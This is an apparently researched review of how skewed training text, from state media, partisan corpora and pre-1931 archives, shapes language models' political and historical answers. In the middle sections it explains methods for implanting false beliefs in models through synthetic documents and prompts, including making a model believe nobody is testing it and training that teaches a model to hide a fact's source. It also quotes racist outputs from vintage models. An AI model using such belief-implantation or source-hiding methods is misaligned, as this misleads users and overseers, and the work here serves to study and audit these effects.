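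The accounts diverge most clearly on Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. The Russian articles say that Crimea "rejoined" Russia after a referendum in which almost 97% voted in favour. The Ukrainian articles describe an annexation and a vote held under pressure from the Russian military. Both sides also reported a clash in the Kerch Strait in November 2018. Russian outlets wrote that Ukrainian vessels had illegally crossed Russia's border, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russian ships had fired on three vessels and seized them. Both reported that Russia had detained the sailors. The outlets disagreed largely over whose waters these were and which part of the event to report.

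The fifty-to-one ratio does not reflect the balance of a model's English training text, because it leaves out private media and the Western press, which also wrote about Crimea at length. It also omits the Ukrainian outlets rated independent, which supplied about three quarters of Ukraine's state media pages in languages other than English.

Li and colleagues then tested how retrieving such articles affects a model's answers. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the claimants' languages and in English. In one setup, the models retrieved only Russian state media for a question in Russian, and only Ukrainian state media for a question in Ukrainian. In another, they retrieved state media from all the claimants for every question.

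The answers depended more on the language of the question when the models retrieved from one country at a time. The researchers compared how often answers matched Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and in the languages of the other claimants. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the match rate was more than twice as high in the controlling country's language when they retrieved English-language state media. Articles in the countries' own languages produced a smaller gap. The English articles may be more partisan, or the models may be more easily swayed in English, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

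Pooling all the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. State media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues describe the lower agreement as a loss of factuality, but Wikipedia was also the answer key, so retrieving from it had a built-in advantage. Which country a territory "belongs to" can also be disputed. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting documents better.

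### Political leaning in English corpora

Ceron and colleagues measured a political imbalance in training text that no government had scripted. They drew random samples of roughly 145,000 to 474,000 documents, almost all in English, from each of six open training sets and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, they kept that label. If the models gave opposite leanings, they used the label from the one designated as the tiebreaker. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled, this method correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it probably undercounts left-leaning text.

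Only about 5% of the documents in the pretraining corpora had a political leaning. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning ones. The two post-training sets contained less political text but leaned further left, with ratios of 4.46 and 6.28 to one.

A check that did not use the classifier also found a left lean. Among documents from 94 popular American news sites, 80 to 86% came from sites that lean left. However, 74 of the 94 sites lean left, so much of this result follows from which sites were on the list. A political leaning in either direction also does not make a document wrong.

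To compare the text with the models' answers, the researchers computed a score for each of eight policy issues:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In a sample of documents from RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon 2 model, 839 supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The difference divided by the total gives a score of 0.59. Each model got a similar score based on its answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. Across seven pairs of model and training set, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.88. The weakest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia, was not statistically significant.

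Each correlation is based on only eight data points. The pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another developer's corpus nearly as well as its own. The result fits the view that models absorb the political leaning of their training text, but it can't rule out some other cause that all the models share.

### How skew arises without anyone targeting models

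Chinese officials wrote their scripts for newspaper readers, mostly before chatbots were widely used. Some actors may now publish text to influence language models, as researchers suspect the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites does, but much of the imbalance in training corpora can arise without anyone intending to influence models.

Money is one cause of the skew. State-owned outlets don't depend on subscriptions, so they can leave their articles open to the programs that collect training text. Many commercial newspapers charge for access, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their articles without payment. Independent public broadcasters have also withdrawn, as the fall in their share of FineWeb shows. Each publisher has good reason to protect its work, but together these decisions leave controlled outlets with a larger share of the free news. Commercial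 corpora may be better balanced than open ones if the developer has paid to license newspaper archives.

Censorship also makes training text one-sided, by removing the rival account. It can turn a 60–40 split into nearly 100–0. None of the counts above can measure this, because they include only text that exists.

Copying then multiplies the text that remains. In China, official wording spreads to company websites, and foreign news outlets may quote scripted articles without knowing their origin. In countries with a free press, many newspapers print the same news agency report. Repeated crawling also duplicates individual pages, as in FineWeb.

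A corpus also contains only text that someone has digitized or written digitally. Li and colleagues note that India is underrepresented or missing in their data because its state media consist mainly of radio and television. A radio account enters a corpus only if somebody transcribed it or wrote about it. A newspaper from an older war enters only if a copy survived in a library and someone scanned it. A side with well-funded archives will therefore leave more training text than one whose records burned or whose witnesses wrote nothing down. This effect is plausible for any country, but none of these studies measured it.

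English dominates training text, which gives an advantage to whoever publishes in it. FineWeb contains over 15 trillion tokens of English, while FineWeb-2 has about 3 trillion words for all other languages combined. The English corpus includes 8.26 million pages from Russian state media and 160,000 from Ukrainian state media. If a small country reports a war mainly in its own language, then even if its press is free, very little of its reporting will appear in the text that most influences large models.

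In a small language, by contrast, very little text can make up a sizeable share of the corpus. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, but that is only about 30,000 pages. Public broadcasters supply about 14,000 pages of Scottish Gaelic and 11,000 of Māori, all from outlets rated independent. These outlets are not censored, and their reporting may be excellent, but a model trained on this corpus still gets 6.4% of its Gaelic text from a few newsrooms, along with their choice of stories and their omissions.

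Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrasing, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Their results on vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries suggest that health authorities can influence models in the same way as state media. A public broadcaster in a small democracy can also publish a great deal in such a language. It is less likely to repeat the same phrasing about a disputed war, because its journalists don't work from a script and competing outlets are free to describe the same events in other words.

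## Experiments that train a model further on one side's account

Counting the one-sided text in a corpus doesn't show how that text affects a model. The cleanest test would be to train two large models from scratch, one with the text and one without it, and compare their answers, but few researchers can afford to do that. Most instead continue training a finished model on one side's text and ask it the same questions before and after. The answers may change for reasons unrelated to the text's viewpoint, such as its language or style, so what the experiment shows about viewpoint depends heavily on what the researchers compare the trained model with.

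### Partisan news and slanted answers

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment of this kind on two models that are now long outdated: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They trained separate copies of each model, each on one of six American corpora of similar size. The corpora were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and came from either news outlets or the discussion site Reddit. The researchers first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, to avoid creating hateful models.

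The researchers measured the result with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, such as that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers. It gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't answer questions, so they had it fill the gap in "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

Further training generally moved the models towards the political leaning of the text, but most of the shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit posts and 0.64 after training on news. The one large shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took the score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training on more text, or going through it more times, did not push RoBERTa towards the ends of the scale. Feng and colleagues concluded that a trained model's leaning is hard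 to change.

The questionnaire may have missed part of the effect, since news reports seldom take a position on such general statements. Another of their tests suggests that small shifts can matter. They trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to sort true political claims from false ones, using the same fact-checked examples for each. The versions previously trained on left-leaning text were more likely to flag falsehoods from right-leaning media and less likely to flag those from left-leaning media, while the right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern. For example, both right-leaning versions classified a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime as true, and both left-leaning versions did the same with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices. The original RoBERTa correctly identified both claims as false. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an average score would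 have hidden most of these differences.

A model can shift much further on much less text if the text consists of answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write roughly 6,000 questions on six American political topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They then trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that covered one topic and all leaned the same way. Their score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. It runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible shift is 2. GPT-3.5 shifted by nearly that much on economic questions after training on right-leaning answers.

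The shift also spread to topics that the training had left out. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science, even though the researchers had removed any training question that touched on a second topic. As few as 100 pairs could shift a model, and the effect persisted when slanted pairs made up only 2% of the training data. One weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, but three human annotators and two other models largely agreed with its labels.

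Chen and colleagues tested post-training, whereas Feng and colleagues tested continued pretraining. The two studies also used different models and measures, so it's unclear how much of the contrast comes from training on answers instead of articles. A small group of people who write or grade example answers could unintentionally tilt a model's account of a war. The spread of a slant from one topic to others also fits the idea that models group writers into types. A few right-leaning answers about race may be enough to indicate what kind of person is answering, and the model can fill in that person's other opinions from its pretraining.

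### Chinese news with and without a script

After counting scripted news in CulturaX, Waight and colleagues ran a training experiment. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training corpus contained very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media.

The researchers prepared three Chinese corpora of 41,517 documents each. The first contained news articles that the central government scripted. The second contained unscripted articles from the same collection of 46 state-controlled newspapers, both official and commercial. They matched each scripted article with an unscripted one of similar length from the same year and on the same broad topic. The third contained general web text from CulturaX, matched only for length, after they removed anything that resembled state-coordinated news.

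They trained a separate copy of the model on each corpus, using up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each, and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. There were more examples than documents, so some documents must have supplied more than one. They then post-trained each saved version on the same 6,706 instructions with model answers, almost all in English, so that it could hold a conversation.

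The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from a model that had received only the English instructions, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the Chinese text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the further-trained model's answer about half the time. When that model had trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80% of the time. All three corpora made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect.

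The answers to two of the questions, translated from Chinese and shortened here, give an idea of the differences after 64,000 examples:

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent, since they follow laws and are monitored |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, with free voting in a multi-party system |
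| Unscripted news | No, a hybrid that includes separation of party and government | Yes, but the government may influence results and must approve candidates |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy that fully reflects the people's will | Yes, with strict oversight and severe punishment of misconduct |

Waight and colleagues use the question about autocracy as their main illustration, and the answers to it closely match the corpora used for training. The answers to the question about elections match less closely, because training on general web text produced a more positive answer than training on unscripted news did. Single answers vary a good deal, so the rate over all 144 questions is much better evidence.

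That rate is hard to interpret without the comparison corpora. Llama 2 had little ability in Chinese, so training it on any Chinese text might have made it more favourable to China. The comparison with general web text shows that this explains part of the effect. Newspaper style, official subjects and state ownership could explain more of it, but the unscripted articles share all of these with the scripted ones. If the scripted articles still have a stronger effect, the most likely reason is what the government wrote in them.

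The matching was loose, however, with topics as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so a scripted report on a party congress might have been paired with an unscripted one on a county office. Some of the difference may therefore come from what the articles were about rather than how they described it, although scripts also determine the subject. The comparison probably understates the total effect of state control, because censors and party officials supervise the unscripted newspapers too.

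Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also made answers more favourable in traditional Chinese and Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean. English answers shifted too, though less than Chinese ones. The effect was stronger in languages that share more tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training had not simply taught the model to favour governments in general.

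The main result held when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from the same family. It also held when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own instead of comparing two. It weakened when they translated the instructions used in post-training into Chinese.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) applied the same method of matched corpora to English, training copies of Qwen3-8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The models then debated simulated users, and the researchers recorded how often each model adopted the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to left-leaning users, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to right-leaning users, especially those on the radical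 right. The experiment measured who can persuade a model rather than what it states as fact, but it shows that training on two reference works about the same subjects can leave a model with opposite leanings.

### How commercial training differs

Waight and colleagues present their experiment as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it imitates commercial training. The most important difference is probably the order of the text. Later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, because later training partly overwrites the effects of earlier training. In this experiment the scripted news came after everything else except the short set of instructions, whereas in ordinary pretraining state-coordinated articles are scattered among billions of other documents.

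The proportions differ too. The 64,000 examples come to at most 33 million tokens, about one part in 460,000 of the 15.1 trillion that the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model. But the further training consisted entirely of scripted news, whereas only 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated wording. To save computing power, the researchers also trained a small set of added numbers and left the model's original ones unchanged. Using an even smaller set made little difference to the results.

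Commercial developers also put far more work into post-training, which can keep a leaning out of the answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards partisan positions while it responded to twelve prompts. Before alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, the model's text took those positions. Afterwards, the model wrote balanced text however the researchers pushed it. The researchers conclude that the model still had the partisan structure but had stopped expressing it.

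The experiment shows that alignment training can stop a leaning from reaching the text, but not that a leaning learned from newspapers would survive inside the model. The researchers' measure of the internal shift depends only on the direction of their push, so it was bound to be the same before and after alignment. If such a leaning did survive, an audit that asked direct political questions could miss it, and it might still affect tasks where nobody had trained the model to be even-handed, such as summarising a report or choosing which events to include in a timeline.

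### Whether a model relies on what it has learned

A model that calls China a democracy may only have picked up a phrase. Slocum and colleagues designed their tests of belief depth to tell phrases apart from something closer to knowledge. They used invented or altered facts, which made it possible to know exactly what the model had read about each one. The 24 false claims fell into four classes, according to how badly they conflicted with what the model had already learned:

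| Class of claim | Example | How well it held after training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held in most tests, and internally indistinguishable from true facts |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held in most tests, and sometimes internally indistinguishable |
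| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Held in most tests, but internally detectable |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny, and internally detectable |

For each claim, the researchers wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, with background, supporting arguments and consequences. A language model then used this description to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and revised each one. Generating them cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents, usually for one claim at a time. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

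One group of tests used tasks that never mentioned the claim. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (350°F is usual), the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that relies on the claim should give a different estimate. The trained models used the implanted claims in such tasks, but failed to use many of those that contradicted basic knowledge. Some effects appeared in only distantly related answers, as when a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The model that graded the answers skipped ambiguous ones, so the rates cover only answers that clearly followed one version or the other.

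The researchers also tested whether the trained models would stand by a false claim when challenged. They told a model that its latest training had contained something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered its acceptance of the claim only slightly. When they asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, it usually failed to flag the claim unless the claim was among the least plausible. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The trained models often kept defending the claim, citing supporting details from the invented world.

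Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's acceptance of implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. None worked consistently. In one case the model's reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still the implanted 450°F. Qwen3-32B is from 2025, and current models reason far longer and better, so the result may not hold for them.

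In one of the failures, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who used only one of these tests would have misjudged the effect of the training.

The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except for the most implausible claims. For a harder test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to catch the implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them, but missed every claim about events after the model's original training text and three of the five about earlier events.

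A probe may flag a claim even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes were responding to words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

### How much text it takes, and of what kind

Training usually began to instill a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. Slocum and colleagues also kept the total amount of training constant but repeated a smaller set of documents. This worked just as well for the more plausible claims but less well for implausible ones. In one case, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced acceptance from 80% to 50%. For a believable claim, repeating a smaller set of articles may therefore work about as well as using many separate ones, which makes duplicate pages in web corpora more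 of a concern.

The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world, supported the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly made the training much more effective, while making the documents look more authentic helped little. This agrees with the theory that models learn consistent errors much as they learn truths. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference.

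With the total held at 40,000 documents, a wider range of document types hardly changed how models answered direct questions, but it made them much better at using the claim in indirect reasoning. Models trained only on paraphrases of a single description did worst on the indirect tests. This result may also apply to the Chinese official wording that Waight and colleagues found on company websites and fiction sites as well as in newspapers. If so, a claim that has spread to many kinds of page should affect a model's reasoning more than one that a single newspaper repeats in the same form. None of these experiments tested this with real state media.

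The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false version before training, which accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted much less.

### Training compared with prompting

A user, developer or search tool can also put a claim into the prompt, without training. Slocum and colleagues tested this by having another model write 20 persuasive instructions for each claim and using the best one. The prompted models used the claims in indirect tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged.

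Sutradhar and Roger (2026) examined this difference more closely in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They wanted to make safety tests cheaper, since a tester may want a model to believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it. They placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt and measured the belief rate, which is how often a model acted on a fact without mentioning its source in either its answer or its reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B often went along with a false fact but almost always named the prompt as its source, so its belief rate on tasks that required using the fact was close to zero.

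The researchers also decoded words from the model's middle layers. When the original model processed text that accepted a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than when there was no false fact. The model followed the prompt but still represented the fact as false internally.

Special training could make models more likely to believe facts given in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, placing the fact each document assumed before it, and then gave the models new facts in the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. The words for falsehood also largely disappeared from the middle layers. But these models abandoned the new facts more often when challenged than models trained on documents about those facts.

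The result was weaker in the largest model Sutradhar and Roger tried, Qwen3.6-27B. After training, it acted on about 90% of new facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the belief rate in the smaller models. They point out that this training could teach a model to hide the source without changing how much it believes the fact.

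Training has also had more effect than instructions on the political positions that models express. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three models to express positions from the progressive left to the conservative right, using tasks such as completing party manifestos and interpreting bills in Congress. The training markedly improved how well the models expressed these positions, and explicit prompts added only minor refinements.

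If a chatbot answers a question about a war using a Russian state news article from a search tool, the model has the article in its context and can name it as the source. If the model learned the same claim in pretraining, it may have no record of the source and will tend to state the claim as fact. These prompting experiments instructed models to accept a fact, which is different from giving them a retrieved article, so the figures don't transfer directly to search.

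### From invented facts to accounts of a war

Researchers could apply the tests of belief depth to a real war by training a model on thousands of documents that all assume the early Russian figure of 2,000 dead civilians in South Ossetia is correct. Asking the model for the death toll would show only whether it had memorised the figure. They could instead ask how many households in the region lost a family member, without mentioning any toll. A model that relied on the figure of 2,000 would give an estimate about twelve times as high as one that relied on the later figure of 162.

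The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that such training would work, because the figure is specific and believable, and contradicts other text but not basic knowledge. A claim about a new war should be easier still to implant, because nothing in the model's earlier training text contradicts it. Even before such training, the models in the study often favoured the false claim that a recent event, such as the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, had never happened, because the real event was so surprising.

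Denials of well-documented atrocities resemble the claims that contradicted basic knowledge, so they should be more fragile. But few atrocities appear in training text as often as the law of gravity. For a massacre in a little-reported war, the evidence might amount to a few hundred documents, which a few thousand consistent denials could outnumber. None of the experiments tested such a case.

The synthetic documents also gave the false claims advantages that real war coverage lacks. They made up half of the text in the last stage of training, and a revision step had made them more consistent. Real newspapers revise their figures and quote the other side to rebut it. But there is vastly more real one-sided text than Slocum and colleagues used. The Russian state media pages in FineWeb are one example, though they cover many subjects and are a tiny part of that dataset. It is still unknown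 how many documents it takes for a model to absorb a claim when they are spread through trillions of tokens instead of concentrated at the end of training.

Justifications are harder to assess. Slocum and colleagues say that they tested isolated facts, and they call interconnected systems of belief and value judgements open problems. A war narrative usually contains both interconnected beliefs and value judgements. The claim that Russia was right to intervene in 2008 depends on claims about who attacked first, what Georgian troops intended and whether a genocide was under way. These claims could support one another, much as the background stories did in the synthetic documents. They also give a critic more claims to challenge, and a model that gave up the genocide claim might give up the justification too.

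Waight and colleagues came closer to testing value judgements. Their questions included whether leaders such as Mao Zedong had done more good than harm, and training on scripted news made the answers as a whole more favourable. But they didn't test whether the trained models kept the favourable view when someone argued against it, or whether it influenced answers to questions that never mentioned China's government.

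Training models on real newspapers from both sides of a war and then applying the tests of belief depth would fill much of this gap. This would work best for denied facts, because most of the tests score an answer by whether it fits a false claim or its true counterpart, and a contested claim has no agreed true counterpart. Researchers could still test whether a model relied on the claim that Russia's intervention was justified, and whether it defended that claim when challenged, but they could not score the model as right or wrong for doing so.

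## Models trained only on the texts of a past era

Researchers in those experiments trained one side's account into models that had already been trained on others. Llama 2, for instance, had presumably been trained on a lot of English text about China before Waight and colleagues added the scripted news. A cleaner case would be a model whose training text never contained the other view. The closest existing examples are vintage models, which researchers train from scratch only on texts written before a chosen year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford credit the term "vintage model" to the AI researcher Owain Evans in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

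A corpus that ends in 1875 contains nothing that later historians wrote or that former colonies published after independence. On any question that later generations judged differently, it contains only the earlier era's views. It is a less exact stand-in for a corpus that lacks an opponent's account, because people at the time also disagreed in print.

A modern chatbot told to answer as a Victorian differs from a model trained only on Victorian texts, because the chatbot has also learned about the twentieth century. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a question touches on it only indirectly.

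Spelling is a simple measure of how much modern language remains when a model imitates an older text. Polish print before 1918 used both "-cya" and "-cja" in words such as *komisya*, and rules adopted that year made "-cja" standard. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports a test in which two modern Polish models continued a text labelled as a newspaper of 1905 in the old spelling. They still used the newer form 97 to 98% of the time, about as often as without the label. After seeing four real passages in the old spelling, one modern model used the newer form 45% of the time and the other 77%, compared with 3% for a vintage model. Both modern models were small, and leading chatbots now imitate period style much better.

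### The main models

Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026, *TIMECAPSULE*) trained TimeCapsule on texts from 1800 to 1875, giving it the earliest cutoff of the main vintage models. The largest of these models is talkie, by Levine and two colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Dates of texts | Corpus | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 16.1 billion words in 136,302 documents | Mainly British, with 37% parliamentary and legal records |
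| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 1800–1918 | 3.1 billion words in 294,369 documents | Polish, mostly issues of periodicals |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | British and American, with 98% from Harvard Library books |
| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 | 260 billion tokens | English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |

TimeCapsule and the Wieszcz-XIX models can only continue a text, while TypewriterLM and talkie also come in versions that answer questions. Even talkie's corpus is less than a fiftieth the size of the one the K2 Team used for its largest model.

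### What they reproduce

Grigorian and Yaghoobian studied how TimeCapsule represents empire by plotting fifty words so that those with similar representations inside the model appeared close together. "Progress" lay near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In BERT, an older model trained on modern text, "progress" lay near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

This is weak evidence that the model treats conquest as progress. Words can be close because writers often discussed them together, and critics of empire used the same words as its defenders. The plot also reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances. BERT and TimeCapsule differ in design as well as in corpus.

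The Polish models produced more explicit prejudice. They were prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The 107-million-parameter model continued it with a stock figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office. The largest model produced an imitation of a demographic study with made-up statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away.

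That prompt names the topic, so it shows only that the model can produce such text. For a fairer estimate, *Wieszcz-XIX* also used 2,577 prompts that named no group. About 12% of the largest model's continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Its developer read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged three to be prejudiced. If that rate held for the rest, about one neutral prompt in a hundred would produce prejudice, but three cases are far too few for a reliable figure. Using models as judges didn't help, because the highest of five models' rates for a similar set was more than six times the lowest.

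The clearest statements come from talkie. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack asked it whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The reply was that it would not, and that "Black and white should be kept separate." That reply comes from one screenshot and could be unusual. Yakura and colleagues sampled the model repeatedly on each of their questions and favoured the position it took most often. The answer they selected on marriage between people of different races was that it is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Both answers give the view directly, without attributing it to anyone, as a model trained on one side's newspapers might give that side's account of a war.

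Vintage models also give little sign of what their corpora lack. The largest Polish model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described it as the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It wrote that Poland joined the European Union in 1669, as if the EU were a union of dynasties. In each case the model filled the gap with the closest material in its corpus and wrote as fluently as usual.

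### Contested wars of the period

No published test seems to cover how vintage models explain the Opium Wars, the Boer War or the Philippine-American War. Luo and colleagues questioned several of these models about 1,744 historical events, but they scored whether a model knew the year and further details, not whose account it followed. The recorded answers about war are mostly forecasts. Asked about a second world war, talkie said that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*

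The First Opium War, which Britain fought against China from 1839 to 1842, would make a good test because British opinion was divided. William Gladstone, a future prime minister, condemned the war in the House of Commons in 1840, so a corpus that includes the parliamentary record should contain both British positions. It would contain very little by Chinese officials or by people in the ports that Britain attacked. A model trained on it could summarise the British debate fairly and still leave out the Chinese account. Anyone who scored its answer only for balance might miss the omission.

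Luo and colleagues describe Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends at different dates from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could also compare these models to see how answers about Germany or Britain change as text written during and after the First World War enters the corpus.

### Preserving or correcting the prejudice

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that developers of historical models should leave the prejudice in. They say that a model that refuses to write racist or imperialist text is useless for studying racism and empire, and that correcting the prejudice would falsify the historical record. They call this principle "archival honesty" and also apply it to the corpus, where they left masculine pronouns five times as frequent as feminine ones.

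They limit the argument to research and creative work and don't recommend wide use of such models as chatbots. *Wieszcz-XIX* makes a similar case for keeping the prejudice, but advises against releasing a public chat version without a filter and a clear explanation of what the model is.

Polay and colleagues criticise talkie, which anyone can chat with online. They don't mention TimeCapsule, but their objection also applies to archival honesty. They argue that because so much was never printed or digitised, a model trained on what remains presents the views of a mostly white, male and elite minority as the voice of the past. In their view, the chat format makes this worse because the slogan "an LM from 1930" suggests a conversation with the period itself.

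Levine and colleagues present talkie partly as a way to simulate talking to someone from the past, and they also hope that studying such models will improve understanding of AI in general. In *Talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford caution that the model's answers reflect the culture and values of its training texts, not the researchers' own views. According to Polay and colleagues, the team also said that training the model to avoid offensive answers would put a "thumb on the scale". The critics reply that the choice of corpus had already biased the model. After the release, the team added a second model that hides flagged messages behind a button marked "Show it anyway". The critics would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and at best one narrow perspective.

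The two positions are closer than they look, because Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that their corpus overrepresents elite British authors and underrepresents workers, colonised people and oral traditions. A model's uncorrected answer can be reliable evidence of what the corpus contains, but it is poor evidence of what people in general thought.

Training the model to refuse racist answers would not solve this problem, because it would remove one view without adding another. If the model refused to answer the question about a Black professor, the user would not learn that W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black sociologist and former university professor, had been publishing for more than thirty years by 1930. Outsiders can't check how much writing by Black authors talkie learned from, because the team has not released its training data.

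### Representing a particular viewpoint

Where texts from a period disagree, a good historical model should be able to give more than one side. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions built from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including books from Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. Each question comes with a description of the source, and many require an answer that fits a particular writer's perspective.

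One question is how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have judged, in 1922, the importance of the British official Thomas Macaulay to Western education in India. In his own text, Basu credited Indians themselves, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial commission of 1882, which gave Macaulay the decisive role. Both accounts were in print in English before 1931, so a model trained on texts from the period could have learned from either.

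The researchers scored models in two ways. The first compared the probability a model gave to the genuine answer with the probabilities it gave to several wrong ones. The basic version of talkie did best overall. On questions that asked for a short passage from a given viewpoint, it ranked the genuine answer first 25% of the time. A version of talkie trained on modern web text managed 14%, which suggests that much of the difference came from the corpus. But each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 13 to 25%. Style also affects these probabilities, and a model may give the genuine answer a higher probability because it sounds old, not because it fits the writer.

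In the second test, models wrote their own answers and a Claude model judged how well each fitted the context. Modern models were far ahead. On tasks that required original passages or dialogue, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, compared with 32.9 for the chat version of talkie. Genuine period answers average 90 on this scale. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description of the source, its score on these tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model was using the description. Six people also compared pairs of answers, and they agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

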